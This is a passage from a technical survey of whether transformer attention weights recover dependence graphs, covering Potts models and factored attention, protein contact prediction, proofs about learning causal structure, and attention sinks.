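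h_i(a) = Σ_j A_ij V(a, s_j)

and a softmax over the symbols turns the scores into probabilities, exp h_i(a) / Σ_b exp h_i(b). This is the Potts conditional with different letters:

| Potts model | Factored attention |
| --- | --- |
| βJ_ij, the coupling between two positions | A_ij, the attention weight |
| U(a, b), the similarity of two symbols | V(a, b), the value matrix |
| Sum over symbols in the denominator | Softmax over symbols at the output |

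In the chain X0 - X1 - X2, a factored layer that matches the Potts conditionals leaves out the indirect link between X0 and X2. Let each variable be + or −, let U be 1 for equal symbols and 0 otherwise, and let βJ be 1 for the two true edges and 0 for X0 - X2. If X1 is +, then X0 is + with probability e/(e + 1) = 0.73, whatever X2 is. X0 and X2 still have a correlation of 0.21 because both tend to agree with X1. A similarity graph would link them, but the Potts conditional for X0 has no term for X2, so a factored layer that reproduces it must give X2 a weight of zero.

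### Masked prediction and pseudo-likelihood

Fitting a Potts model by maximum likelihood requires Z, a sum over every possible sequence. With 20 positions and 20 symbols, the sum has about 10²⁶ terms. Pseudo-likelihood avoids Z, because the probability of one position given the others needs a sum over only 20 symbols. Its loss for one sequence is

−Σ_i log P(s_i | rest)

Masked language modelling, a common way to train transformers, hides a symbol and penalises the model by minus the log of the probability it assigned to the true symbol. If training hides each position in turn, the average penalty is the sum above divided by L. Training a factored layer this way is therefore the same as fitting the Potts model by pseudo-likelihood, a method statisticians devised long before transformers.

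Pseudo-likelihood is consistent, meaning its estimates converge to the true parameters as the sample grows. This holds because, with unlimited data, the average penalty at a position is smallest when the model's conditional distribution equals the true one. If the data come from a Potts model of this form, a single setting of A and V achieves this at all positions, and the conditional distributions determine the couplings. Doubling V and halving A does not change the prediction, so an attention map recovers the couplings only up to scale, which is enough to rank the edges.

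Ordinary masked language modelling hides several symbols at once, so the model predicts each without seeing the others, and the equality no longer holds exactly. The difference seems to matter little in practice. On protein data, Bhattacharya and colleagues found that exact pseudo-likelihood gave only slightly more accurate graphs than masked language modelling, for both factored attention and Potts models.

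The guarantee requires that the data come from a model with pairwise couplings and a shared similarity matrix, that the sequences be independent samples, and that training find the best fit. Theory about gradient descent on attention layers deals with the last condition. The layer must also be able to express the true couplings, and the softmax over positions affects whether it can.

### What the softmax costs

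The Potts formula has a counterpart to the softmax over symbols but not to the softmax over positions, which produces A. The softmax over positions makes every weight positive and every row sum to 1, whereas Potts couplings can have any sign and size. A can be proportional to the couplings only if no coupling is negative and every row of J has the same sum.

The chain violates this condition. The rows of X0 and X2 each contain one coupling, and the row of X1 contains both, so equal sums would require J01 = J01 + J12, and therefore J12 = 0. The same argument excludes any graph in which a variable has a single neighbour and that neighbour has others, including every tree with more than two variables. The condition also excludes most graphs with hubs. Suppose three regulator genes control fifty target genes and there are no other links. Each coupling appears once in the targets' rows and once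 in the regulators' rows, so the two groups of rows have the same total. If every row has the same sum, fifty rows and three rows can only have the same total when that sum is zero. A ring of variables with equally strong couplings does satisfy the condition.

The layer of Rende and colleagues avoids this restriction. Its softmax runs over all positions, including the hidden one, and the hidden symbol has a value of zero. A position's weight on itself therefore doesn't affect the prediction and can take up the rest of the row. In the chain, X1 can split its weight equally between X0 and X2, while X0 and X2 each put 0.5 on X1 and 0.5 on themselves. With V equal to 2U, every prediction matches the Potts model. The weights between different positions are then proportional to the couplings, and the diagonal weights have no meaning. A layer that blocks attention to the token itself, like the hand-built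 head in the first section, must have equal row totals, so it cannot represent the chain.

The restriction on signs is harder to remove. A single head uses one value matrix for all pairs, so if V favours equal symbols, it favours them on every edge. One head therefore cannot represent a gene that activates one target and represses another. Two heads can, with one value matrix for agreement and another for disagreement, but the graph is then split between two attention maps whose meaning depends on their value matrices. If two heads have the same attention map and opposite value matrices, their effects cancel, and the averaged attention map shows edges although the model contains no coupling.

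### A test with known couplings

Rende and colleagues checked the result on simulated data. They drew a symmetric matrix J of zeros and ones over 20 positions and a random similarity matrix over 20 symbols, and generated 3,000 sequences from the Potts model. They set β so that two sequences differed at 30% of positions on average, which is typical of protein families. They trained a factored layer and ordinary transformers of one and three layers to fill in hidden symbols.

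The factored layer reached the lowest possible test loss, and its attention map reproduced J. A single ordinary layer had a higher loss, and its map recovered J only partly. Three ordinary layers predicted better than one, but there is no simple way to combine several nonlinear layers into one map. Rende and colleagues plotted the average of the last two layers for comparison. They also varied how much a single layer mixed symbols and positions, and the loss was lowest with no mixing.

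This test is fair for the algebra but narrow for attention, because the data come from exactly the kind of model that the factored layer can represent. The layer's success shows that training works in practice, at this size, when the assumptions are true. The more informative result is that an ordinary layer trained on the same data, with the same objective, recovered the graph less well. The ordinary layer can compute its weights from the symbols, but this didn't help because the true couplings did not depend on the symbols.

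The team also worked out how many samples the layer needs in a version with Gaussian variables and a squared error, where it predicts one variable as a weighted sum of the others with a penalty on the squared weights. This is the neighbourhood selection regression with a different penalty, so with unlimited data and no penalty the weights are again −Ω_ab/Ω_aa. The test error first rises as the sample grows, peaks when there are as many samples as positions, and then falls. The analysis leaves out the softmax, so it does not cover the restrictions on the weights' signs and row totals. In simulations with the actual layer, the error curve had the same shape but peaked at a different sample size.

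### Dependence among more than two variables

A pairwise model can miss dependence entirely. Let X0 and X1 be independent coin flips, and let X2 be 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. Each pair of variables is independent, but any two determine the third, so the graph of conditional dependence joins all three pairs. The best-fitting pairwise Potts model has no couplings, and a factored layer would show none either.

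Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, measured this limit. They generated 25,600 sequences from a model whose symbols interact in groups of four. The loss of a single factored layer fell to that of the best pairwise approximation, but no lower. With a squaring step between stacked factored layers, two layers reached the best three-way approximation and three layers reproduced the four-way model. A stack of n such layers can express interactions among up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 variables.

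The extra layers improve the fit but make the attention weights harder to interpret. In the two-layer model, the coupling among positions i, k and l is the sum over intermediate positions j of A⁽²⁾_ij A⁽¹⁾_jk A⁽¹⁾_jl, where the superscripts number the layers. The first layer's matrix therefore no longer gives the couplings between pairs, and a pairwise graph cannot represent the three-way terms.

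### Protein families as a test case

Proteins have provided the main test on real data. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which 20 kinds are common, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Biologists group evolutionarily related proteins into families and align their sequences so that corresponding positions fall in the same column. Each column is a variable with 21 values, one for each common amino acid and one for gaps. If two positions touch in the folded protein, a change at one often requires a change at the other, so the columns vary together.

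Columns also vary together when their positions both touch a third one, which is the same problem as in the chain. In *Improved contact prediction in proteins*, Ekeberg, Lövkvist and colleagues (2013) describe this as the central difficulty and report that contact predictions became much more accurate when researchers replaced raw correlations with the couplings of a Potts model. In the protein version, each pair of positions has its own 21 by 21 matrix of couplings, with one entry for each combination of symbols. Ekeberg and colleagues fitted these matrices by pseudo-likelihood, which outperformed the approximations in use until then. For one of their 17 protein families, the 80 highest-scoring pairs were all real contacts, as were 156 of the top 200.

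Contacts only approximate the true dependence graph. In the same data, almost all strongly coupled pairs were close together, but most close pairs were not strongly coupled. If two touching positions never vary, the alignment contains no statistical evidence of their contact, so no method that uses only the alignment can find it. Missing contacts are therefore weak evidence against a learned graph, and false contacts near the top of the ranking are stronger evidence.

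Related proteins are not independent samples either, since they share ancestors. Ekeberg and colleagues reduce the resulting bias by giving less weight to sequences that closely resemble others. According to *Protein language models trained on multiple sequence alignments learn phylogenetic relationships*, transformers trained on alignments also pick up this shared ancestry, which is unrelated to contacts.

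Bhattacharya and colleagues compared four models on 748 families. Their factored layer has many heads, and its couplings are

W_ij(a, b) = Σ_h ½(A^h_ij + A^h_ji) V^h(a, b)

where h runs over the heads. Averaging each attention matrix with its transpose makes the couplings symmetric and also loosens the condition on row totals. For the chain, the two ends can put all their weight on X1 while X1 splits its weight equally. Both true edges then get 0.75 and X0 - X2 gets zero, even though no position uses any weight on itself.

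The layer shares its value matrices among all pairs of positions, while a Potts model estimates a separate matrix for each pair. For a protein with 400 positions and 20 symbols, the Potts model needs about 32 million coupling parameters. A factored layer with 256 heads and queries and keys of length 32 needs 6.7 million. The smaller number of parameters suits real proteins, because 80% of the amino acids in the structures the team examined had four contacts or fewer.

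The table shows median precision at L, which covers the top L pairs rather than the top L/2 and excludes pairs less than six positions apart.

| Model | Trained on | Contacts read from | Median precision at L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Potts model | One family's alignment | Full coupling tensor | 0.47 |
| Factored attention | One family's alignment | Full coupling tensor | 0.46 |
| One ordinary attention layer | One family's alignment | Attention maps averaged over heads | Lower at every alignment size |
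| ProtBERT-BFD | Large database of unaligned proteins | Six of 480 attention maps | 0.48 |

The theory predicts the near-tie between the first two models. The near-tie is not yet evidence that attention weights alone form a good graph, because the team scored both models from W. For each pair of positions, they took the Frobenius norm of the matrix W_ij (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), so the score depends on the value matrices as well as the attention weights. They then subtracted a background term that is large for positions with high scores everywhere. This correction raised precision at L by a median of 0.10 for the Potts model and 0.07 for factored attention, but made almost no difference to the other two models.

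The ordinary layer's lower score may reflect how the team extracted its attention maps as well as the layer itself. The layer's attention depends on the sequence, but the team computed the maps from the positions alone and averaged them over heads, without using the layer's values.

ProtBERT-BFD is a transformer with 30 layers of 16 heads each, trained without alignments. To get its score of 0.48, the team ranked its 480 heads by their precision on 500 families with known structures and averaged the best six, so its graph depends on labels that the Potts model did not need. It did better than the other models on families with fewer than 256 sequences, where a model trained on one alignment has little data. The advantage disappeared for families with more than 1,024 sequences.

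A further experiment supports the formula's separation of the graph, in A, from the properties of the symbols, in V. The team trained a factored layer on a single family, froze its value matrices, and trained only the queries and keys for the other 747. Precision at L fell by more than 0.05 in only six families, and by 0.11 at worst. The value matrices evidently describe how amino acids interact in proteins generally, and the attention weights can capture nearly everything specific to one family.

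### Contacts from the attention matrices alone

In biology, direct coupling analysis means finding contacts through Potts couplings. In *Direct coupling analysis and the attention mechanism*, Caredda and Pagnani (2025) trained a factored layer, AttentionDCA, by pseudo-likelihood. They scored its contacts in two ways, with the Frobenius norm of the full couplings and with the symmetrised attention weights summed over heads. The second score does not use the value matrices, so it tests the attention weights alone.

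The two scores were comparable, with each doing better on some protein families. This is the most direct support from real data for reading a factored layer's attention map as a graph. It also shows that heads with opposing value matrices did not spoil the sum in these families, although the formula allows them to.

With the Frobenius score, AttentionDCA also performed close to a standard Potts model on nine families while using about a fifth of the parameters. Its precision at L ranged from slightly above the Potts model's (0.895 against 0.880) to below it (0.878 against 0.939). These values are about twice those reported by Bhattacharya and colleagues, largely because the tests differ. Caredda and Pagnani chose nine large families and counted two positions as touching if any of their non-hydrogen atoms came within 8 ångströms. Bhattacharya and colleagues used a stricter rule, measuring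 the distance between one specific carbon atom in each position.

The study also exposed a weakness in the consistency argument. The product of queries and keys and the softmax over it make training non-convex, so different random starts end in different solutions. A core of contacts appeared in every run while the others varied, and merging about 20 runs gave a stable result. A factored layer with as many parameters as the Potts model did noticeably worse, and the best versions had between 5% and 20% as many. The trained adjacency matrices of the chemical plant also varied between runs, but in this study the true contacts are known, and the stable part of the graph contains real ones.

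Individual heads were harder to interpret. A single head usually has an asymmetric attention matrix, and Caredda and Pagnani could not establish whether any head specialises in a particular kind of structure. They inferred the graph only from all the heads combined.

If their layer generates sequences from left to right, its couplings no longer represent direct interactions, because it predicts each position only from the earlier ones. In the Gaussian chain, for example, a model that generates X0, then X2, then X1 has to predict X2 from X0 alone, with a coefficient of 0.64, even though the graph has no edge between them. Caredda and Pagnani therefore used a different score for this version, based on how the effect of two simultaneous mutations differs from the sum of their separate effects.

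### Pretrained protein language models

The proof does not cover a deep transformer trained on millions of different proteins. Its attention depends on the input, its layers interact, and it is not given an alignment. The attention in some of its heads nevertheless corresponds to contacts. Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020), in *BERTology Meets Biology*, examined five such models. In the best head of each model, between 44.5% and 63.2% of attention weights above 0.3 joined positions in contact, while only 1.3% of all pairs were contacts.

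These are the best heads out of hundreds, and other heads attend to other features. One head in the smallest model placed 49% of its strong weights on binding sites, where the protein attaches to other molecules. A binding site is a property of one position, so a large weight on it need not mean that two positions depend on each other. Vig and colleagues call their analysis "purely associative", meaning it does not show that the model uses these weights to make its predictions.

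Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, confirms that the signal is concentrated in a few heads. Thorstenson ranked the heads of several models by their precision on ten proteins with known contacts, then averaged the attention maps of the top ten heads without further fitting. On 29 proteins that the ESM-2 model had probably not seen in training, precision among the top L/2 long-range pairs was 0.46, compared with 0.37 for a perturbation readout that infers contacts from the model's responses to substitutions. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) developed that readout in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*.

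Both methods scored 30 to 36 percentage points higher on an older benchmark. Thorstenson treats this gap as an upper limit on how much overlap between test and training proteins inflated earlier results, since the newer proteins may also be harder. The contact signal nearly vanished in two models trained to predict each amino acid from the preceding ones. The larger model's best single head had a precision of 0.19 on the older benchmark, compared with 0.68 for ESM-2. That fits the Potts argument, which requires each position to have access to all the others, although the models also differ in other ways.

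Biohub (2026) released ESMC, the successor to ESM-2, in May 2026. Its largest version has 6 billion parameters, and Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* reports that contact precision rose steadily with training compute up to that size. These tests predicted contacts with a logistic regression fitted to known structures, so the precision shows that the model contains the information, but not that a reader could find the graph in its attention maps without the regression.

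It is a separate question whether these models compute contacts the way a Potts model does. Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, renamed the 20 amino acids in a protein family, replacing each letter with another throughout. This leaves the statistical relations between columns unchanged, so a Potts model refitted to the renamed alignment returns the same contacts. A factored layer retrained from scratch does too, because permuting the rows and columns of V gives the same fit with the same A.

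The pretrained models, by contrast, lost most of their own top contacts when all 20 letters were randomly renamed. On average over nine proteins, ESM-2 kept only 1.5% of them, and MSA Transformer, which reads the alignment as its input, kept 15%. Larger models did no better: an ESM-2 with 8 million parameters kept 4.2%, and one with 3 billion kept 3.5%. Batra and Keluskar extracted these contacts by perturbation, but ESM-2's own contact predictor gave a similar result.

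The kind of renaming mattered. When letters were swapped only within groups of chemically similar amino acids, ESM-2 kept 66% of its contacts. In one protein, such a renaming changed 76 of 104 positions and preserved 70% of the contacts, while random substitutions at the same 76 positions preserved 1.3%. Batra and Keluskar conclude that the models rely on the identities of the amino acids and do not compute contacts from column statistics alone.

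Failing this test does not show that a pretrained transformer's contact maps are wrong for natural proteins, so the result is less damaging to the idea of a learned dependence graph than it appears. The transformer learned its chemistry from natural sequences and was not retrained on the renamed ones. A factored layer trained on natural proteins, with its value matrices then frozen, could also fail even though it is a Potts model, because those matrices describe specific amino acids. The failure does show that a good match with contacts is not enough to establish that a model has estimated the couplings of a Potts model, since chemical patterns learned from other families can produce the same match.

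## Proofs that training can drive attention to the true graph

For a factored layer, the best possible fit to Potts data has the true graph in its attention weights, but gradient descent might not reach that fit. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, proved that training does find the graph for a small transformer if every variable has at most one direct cause. They also showed that a measure of dependence between pairs of variables drives the weights during training. This measure is enough to find a tree, but not every graph.

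### A task that requires the graph

Every training sequence has T positions, each holding one of S symbols. A hidden causal graph, the same for all sequences, gives each position either one parent among the earlier positions or no parent. Each sequence has its own transition rule, a table π whose entry π(b|a) is the probability that a child holds symbol b if its parent holds symbol a. Nichani and colleagues draw this rule at random, then fill the positions without parents from the distribution that the rule leaves unchanged, and the others by applying the rule to the parent's symbol. The last position gets a uniformly random symbol, and the model has to predict which symbol the rule would produce from it.

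Each sequence has a different rule, so the model cannot memorise one and has to estimate it from the sequence itself. If the last symbol is B, it should find the positions whose parent holds B and average the symbols there, which it can do only if it has learned where the parents are.

Two attention layers are enough. In the first, each position attends to its parent and copies the parent's symbol into its own vector. In the second, the last position attends to all positions whose copied symbol matches its own and averages the original symbols at those positions. The first layer's attention map is then the graph's adjacency matrix, with a 1 in the parent's column of each child's row. When the graph is a chain, this circuit is an induction head, which language models use to find earlier occurrences of the current word and predict whatever followed them.

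The proof concerns a simplified version of this transformer with two trainable matrices. The first, A1, holds the first layer's scores for pairs of positions, so attention there depends on position alone, as in factored attention. The second, A2, compares symbols in the second layer. Training starts with A1 at zero, which spreads each position's attention evenly over itself and the earlier positions, and with A2 at a small multiple of the identity matrix. Gradient descent trains A1 with A2 fixed, then A2 with A1 fixed. The gradients are averages over all possible sequences, as if the data were unlimited.

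### Why the parent's weight grows fastest

Mutual information compares the joint distribution of two variables with the one they would have if they were independent. The usual version averages the logarithm of the ratio P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)). The chi-squared version averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1:

I_χ²(X, Y) = Σ_ab P(a, b)² / (P(a)P(b)) − 1

Both versions are 0 for independent variables and positive otherwise. Both also obey the data processing inequality: if X0 affects X2 only through X1, then the mutual information between X0 and X2 is at most that between X1 and X2.

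In an example chain X0 → X1 → X2 with two symbols, each child copies its parent but flips the symbol with probability 0.1. For X1 and X2, the two matching pairs of symbols have probability 0.45 each and the two mismatched pairs have 0.05 each. All four pairs would each have probability 0.25 if X1 and X2 were independent, so their chi-squared information is 2 × 0.45²/0.25 + 2 × 0.05²/0.25 − 1 = 0.64. X0 and X2 differ if exactly one of the two steps flips the symbol, which has probability 0.18, so their chi-squared information is 0.41 by the same formula.

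The key lemma gives the gradient of the loss with respect to A1. Apart from a constant factor and an error that shrinks in long sequences, gradient descent changes the score of position i for position j in proportion to

w_ij (g_ij − Σ_k w_ik g_ik)

Here w_ij is the current attention weight, and g_ij is the average over the random rules of

Σ_ab P(x_j = a, x_i = b) π(b|a) / μ(b) − 1

where μ(b) is the overall frequency of symbol b. The value of g_ij is large if the symbols at j and i look as though the rule had produced one from the other. A score rises if its g is above the weighted average of its row and falls if it is below.

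If j is the parent of i, the rule did produce one symbol from the other, and g_ij equals their chi-squared information, which is 0.64 in the example. The two quantities differ for any other position. For the grandparent X0, g is 0.512, while the chi-squared information with X2 is 0.41. Nichani and colleagues prove that g_ij is at most the average of the parent's and position j's chi-squared information with i, which is 0.525 here. This average is less than the parent's value because of the data processing inequality. The parent's score therefore rises fastest and stays ahead until its weight is close to 1. If a position has no parent, every g is 0, so its attention stays spread almost evenly.

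At the end of training, each child's weight on its true parent falls short of 1 by an amount proportional to 1/T, and the prediction loss approaches its minimum as the sequences get longer. The trained model also predicts well under rules unlike those in training, as long as no transition is too improbable. Nichani and colleagues note that the first stage works like the Chow-Liu method for variables whose order is known, which connects each variable to the earlier one that shares the most mutual information with it.

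### What the guarantee depends on

The mask that blocks attention to later positions determines the direction of the arrows. In the binary chain, X1 has chi-squared information of 0.64 with both its parent X0 and its child X2, and only the mask stops X1 from attending to X2. Genes and table columns usually have no such order.

The proof also relies on the rule changing between sequences. A position may attend to itself, and if every sequence used a flip probability of 0.1, its own g would be 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, more than the parent's 0.64. When children mostly copy their parents, looking for the same symbol elsewhere in the sequence gives a fair prediction without using the parents. The proof excludes this case by requiring that the rules average out to a uniform one. If half of the sequences flip with probability 0.1 and the other half with probability 0.9, g averages 0 for the position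 itself and for its grandparent, but is 0.64 for the parent in both halves. In most tables and sensor networks, the same relations hold in every row, which is closer to the excluded case. Masking each position's attention to itself would remove the problem of its own g exceeding its parent's.

All edges in a sequence also share one rule, so the model can pool them to estimate that rule. A gene network that mixes activation and repression breaks this assumption.

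Hubs are also a problem because the theorem requires a long effective sequence. The effective length is T divided by the largest number of leaves (positions without children) in any one tree. A regulator with fifty direct targets gives a sequence of 51 positions with 50 leaves, so its effective length is about 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. All fifty targets show the rule applied to the same parent symbol, so the sequence has no information about what follows any other symbol.

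Nichani and colleagues also ran experiments without some of the simplifications, training complete two-layer attention-only transformers with one head per layer. The weights started at zero, and the sequences had 20 positions, with symbols drawn from a vocabulary of 10. Most of the weights stayed small, but the block of first-layer weights that links positions to positions converged to the adjacency matrix, whether the graph was a chain, a set of separate pairs or random. In a transformer with feed-forward layers, the first-layer attention map showed nearly the same pattern when averaged over 1,024 sequences.

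On 20 random graphs with three symbols, the first layer put an average weight of 0.837 on the true parent, with a standard deviation of 0.054 across graphs. This average covers only positions that have a parent, but recovering the graph also requires identifying those that do not. A parentless variable in the second position splits its attention equally between itself and the first variable, and the resulting weight of 0.5 can easily be mistaken for an edge.

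### One head for each parent

When each position has several parents, Nichani and colleagues can construct a solution but not prove that training finds it. With k parents per position, the first layer needs k heads, each copying a different parent. In the second layer, the last position attends to positions whose parent symbols all match those that should determine the next symbol. In three experiments with two or three parents, the trained heads divided the parents among themselves in this way. The team had to start the weights from small random values, because heads that start identical receive identical gradients and never separate.

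*Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves convergence when variables have several parents, by replacing the training objective. It starts from the objective that Nichani and colleagues had in effect used for trees, which multiplies mutual information by attention weight for each pair and maximises the sum over all pairs. With one head, this moves each child's attention to its most informative predecessor. With two heads, both end up on the same parent, because they use the same table of mutual information and the sum is no larger when they differ. Cheng and colleagues call this head collapse. In their experiment on a graph of ten variables, the two heads produced identical maps showing only one parent per child.

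A prediction loss discourages this kind of duplication, because a second copy of one parent gives the model no information about the other. That may be why the attention heads in Nichani and colleagues' work attended to different parents, but there is no proof that they must.

Cheng and colleagues instead give each head its own table of scores. For each parent slot, they define a marginal kernel, which is the probability of each child symbol given that parent's symbol, averaged over the other parents. The kernel-guided mutual information for head ℓ then measures how well a pair of positions fits the ℓ-th marginal kernel. In the version based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, the score is

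Σ_ab P(x_j = a) π_ℓ(b|a) log [ P(x_j = a, x_i = b) / (P(x_j = a)P(x_i = b)) ]

where π_ℓ is the marginal kernel. Ordinary mutual information has the actual joint probability in place of the first two factors.

Suppose a child has two parents, A and B, which are independent fair coins. It copies A with probability 0.6, copies B with probability 0.3 and otherwise tosses a coin of its own. Its correlation is then 0.6 with A and 0.3 with B, and the scores are:

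| Score | A | B | Head attends to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary mutual information, either head | 0.193 | 0.046 | A |
| KL version, head for A | 0.193 | 0.139 | A |
| KL version, head for B | −0.015 | 0.046 | B |
| Chi-squared version, head for A | 0.36 | 0.18 | A |
| Chi-squared version, head for B | 0.18 | 0.09 | A |

The KL version of the score separates the parents, but the chi-squared version does not. With two equally frequent symbols, the chi-squared score is the product of the kernel's correlation and the pair's correlation, so the stronger parent scores highest for both heads. Cheng and colleagues prove that, for any version of the score, gradient ascent moves each head's attention to its highest-scoring candidate. The number of steps grows roughly as T² log T and shrinks as the gap between the best and second-best scores widens. Consistent with the difference between the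 two versions, they prove only for the KL version that the highest-scoring candidate is the correct parent.

Even that proof assumes that the parents of every child have the same joint distribution, which does not hold for all graphs. It holds in a chain where each variable depends on the k before it. It generally fails if variables 1 and 2 are the parents of 3, and 1 and 3 are the parents of 4, because 1 influences 3 but not 2. The ten-variable test graph contains this pattern, but both versions of the score still recovered the graph, so the method may tolerate some mismatch.

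Cheng and colleagues also compared the KL version with established methods on five datasets of 10,000 samples each. It recovered the graph perfectly (F1 of 1.00), as did two classical search methods that also received the order of the variables. The PC algorithm, which did not receive the order, scored 0.27. However, Cheng and colleagues describe how to estimate the scores from samples only for the chi-squared version, and their attention maps for the KL version used exact values calculated from the known rule. If the comparison also used exact values, the perfect result is little evidence that the method can recover the graph from data.

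This objective differs greatly from next-token training. The layer in the proof outputs the attention matrix itself, and the data enter only through the table of scores, which must be computed before training begins. A program that picks the largest entry in each row of that table would find the same parents without a transformer. Building the table also requires knowing how each parent slot affects a child. The chi-squared estimator gets this from extra tokens at the end of each sequence, where the experimenter sets k random parent symbols and records what the rule produces. The result shows that attention can represent a graph with several parents per node, one per head, but not that training a forecaster will produce this arrangement.

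### Graphs that change with the input

In all these tasks, the graph is fixed, so training can store it in the weights. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structures In-Context*, instead keep the rule fixed and change the graph with every input. Each input contains L example sequences from one random tree, followed by one more sequence from the same tree. The model has to infer the tree from the examples and predict the last sequence symbol by symbol.

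The best method is Bayes' rule. Before any examples, every earlier position is equally likely to be the parent of position h. After L examples, the probability that position m is the parent is proportional to

exp( Σ_l log π(x_h | x_m in example l) )

Dividing by the sum over all candidates gives a softmax, the operation that produces attention weights. For example, suppose X2 matched X1 in nine of ten examples and X0 in eight, and the flip probability is 0.1. The data are then 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as likely if X1 is the parent as if X0 is, so X1 has probability 0.9 and X0 has probability 0.1.

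Wei and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can perform this calculation to any desired accuracy. Each head in the first layer copies the symbol that the same position held in one of the earlier examples, so every position has a list of its past values. The second layer compares these lists using a trained matrix. If the matrix contains the logarithms of the transition probabilities, the attention weight on a candidate equals the probability, given the examples, that it is the parent, which is an unusually clear meaning for an attention weight. With more examples, the weight on the true parent tends to 1.

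Trained models came close to this solution. Their second-layer attention maps picked out the true parents, and the models chose parents about as accurately as Bayes' rule across different numbers of examples. In a model with 20 symbols, the trained matrix also matched the logarithms of the rule, up to constants that cancel in the softmax. Standard transformers with feed-forward layers chose parents about as well. Wei and colleagues prove that, under certain starting conditions, the true parent's score has a gradient at least as large as any other candidate's at the first training step, but they do not prove that training converges.

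The graph also appears in a different layer. In the model of Nichani and colleagues, it is the first layer's attention map. Here the first layer only copies past values, and the graph appears in the second layer's map. Averaging the maps over layers, a common way to read out a graph, would mix the graph with this copying.

For continuous variables, the match with Bayes' rule is not exact. Wei and colleagues tested a system in which each child is a rotated and shrunken copy of its parent plus Gaussian noise. The correct score for a candidate parent includes the square of the candidate's own values, but an attention score only multiplies the candidate's values by the child's. The transformer chose parents noticeably less well than Bayes' rule when there were few examples, and about equally well with close to 20. Sensor readings and gene expression levels are continuous, so this gap matters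 more for them than the exact result for symbols does.

### Parents that carry no information alone

In every proof above, the score that steers attention compares a child with one candidate parent at a time. Suppose X0 and X1 are independent and uniform on 0, 1 and 2. Let X2 be their sum modulo 3 (the remainder after dividing by 3) with probability 0.9, and each of the other two values with probability 0.05. The two parents together have mutual information 0.70 with X2, out of a maximum of log 3 = 1.10, but neither parent alone carries any information about it, as in the coin-flip example of the previous section.

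The mutual information between X2 and either parent is therefore 0, and so is the chi-squared version. The data processing inequality still holds, but it only guarantees that more distant ancestors score no higher than the parent, and here everything scores 0. A layer that follows these scores spreads its attention evenly, as it would for a variable without parents. Kernel-guided mutual information fails too. Cheng and colleagues assume that the parents' marginal kernels differ, but here both kernels are the same table, with 1/3 in every entry, so both parents score 0 for both heads.

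Pairwise scores can also select the wrong variable. Suppose we add X3, a second noisy sum of X0 and X1 with its own independent noise. X2 and X3 agree with probability 0.815 and have mutual information 0.49, while X3 has zero mutual information with each of its true parents, X0 and X1. Ranking by ordinary mutual information would therefore give all of X3's attention to X2, which is not one of its causes.

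The multi-head construction of Nichani and colleagues can represent this case, since its second layer compares complete sets of parent symbols and works for any rule. The construction is hard to learn by training, because at the start the second layer's scores are small and its output responds to each head almost separately. Copying one parent then does not improve the prediction, so the gradient does not favour either parent. Their experiments avoid the problem by drawing the rules at random, since a random rule almost always leaves some dependence between a child and each parent. Training might still find the parents through weaker effects, and a later section describes experiments on modulo-3 sequences that test this.

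Work on arithmetic suggests that such obstacles can last a long time. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that transformers trained on addition first learn the most accessible correlations, which make other parts of the task learnable. When the researchers replaced the thousands digit of every answer with a random digit, error rates for most of the lower digits stayed near chance even after hundreds of thousands of training steps.

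## Reasons attention weights can mislead

The proofs so far cover simplified layers, or tasks that a model can solve only by finding the graph. They don't extend to ordinary transformers, and critics have identified four ways in which the weights of those models can differ from the dependence in the data. First, the softmax forces every token to attend to something. Second, a weight leaves out the size of the vector it multiplies. Third, many sets of weights can produce the same output. Fourth, in deep models, a token no longer represents a single variable. Most of the evidence comes from language, where the tokens are words, but the same mechanisms apply when the tokens are sensors or genes.

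### Every row must sum to 1

Suppose we add a variable X3 to the chain X0 - X1 - X2. X3 is independent of the other three, so its row in the graph should be empty. But if a head masks each token's attention to itself, X3's weights on the other variables must sum to 1. Scores of 0.1, 0 and −0.1 for X0, X1 and X2, which might differ only through noise in training, give weights of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. The equal-share cutting rule keeps every entry above 1/3, so it draws an edge between X3 and X0. It will draw at least one false edge in this row unless all three scores are exactly equal. Neighbourhood selection avoids this problem because a regression can set all of X3's coefficients to zero.

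The false weight can also make predictions less accurate, since it mixes X0's value into the prediction of an unrelated variable. A model therefore benefits from having somewhere to put unused weight. A token can put it on itself, as in the factored layer of Rende and colleagues, or on an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of the weight from many other tokens and adds almost nothing to them.

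Attention sinks are common in language models. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted a head as having a sink if the first token received an average weight above 0.3. In LLaMA3-8B, 99% of heads met this condition on ordinary text, and 91% did on sequences of randomly drawn tokens. Random tokens do not depend on one another, so the large weights in those sequences cannot reflect dependence.

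The team then trained small language models with altered attention layers. With standard attention, 18% of heads had a sink on the first token. When the team included an extra slot whose value vector was always zero, so that it added nothing to any token, 73% of heads used that slot as a sink and the first token stopped being one. The validation loss hardly changed (3.72 against 3.73). Replacing the softmax with sigmoid scores, which need not sum to 1, cut the share of heads with a sink to 0.4%, with a loss of 3.70.

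*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require a sink. In the paper's task, each sequence starts with a fixed marker, followed by tokens with random content, one of which is a trigger. The model must output the average of the content tokens so far at the trigger, and zero everywhere else. A single softmax layer that does this with a small enough error must put nearly all its weight on the starting marker at every position other than the trigger. If it put weight on a content token there, that token would affect the output unless the value matrix mapped it to zero, and then the layer could not include the token in the average at the trigger. With several layers, the proof guarantees a sink only in some layer at some position. Attention that uses a ReLU instead of a softmax solves the task with no weight on the marker. The survey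 *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) also attributes sinks to the sum-to-one constraint, and describes them as a way for a head to do nothing.

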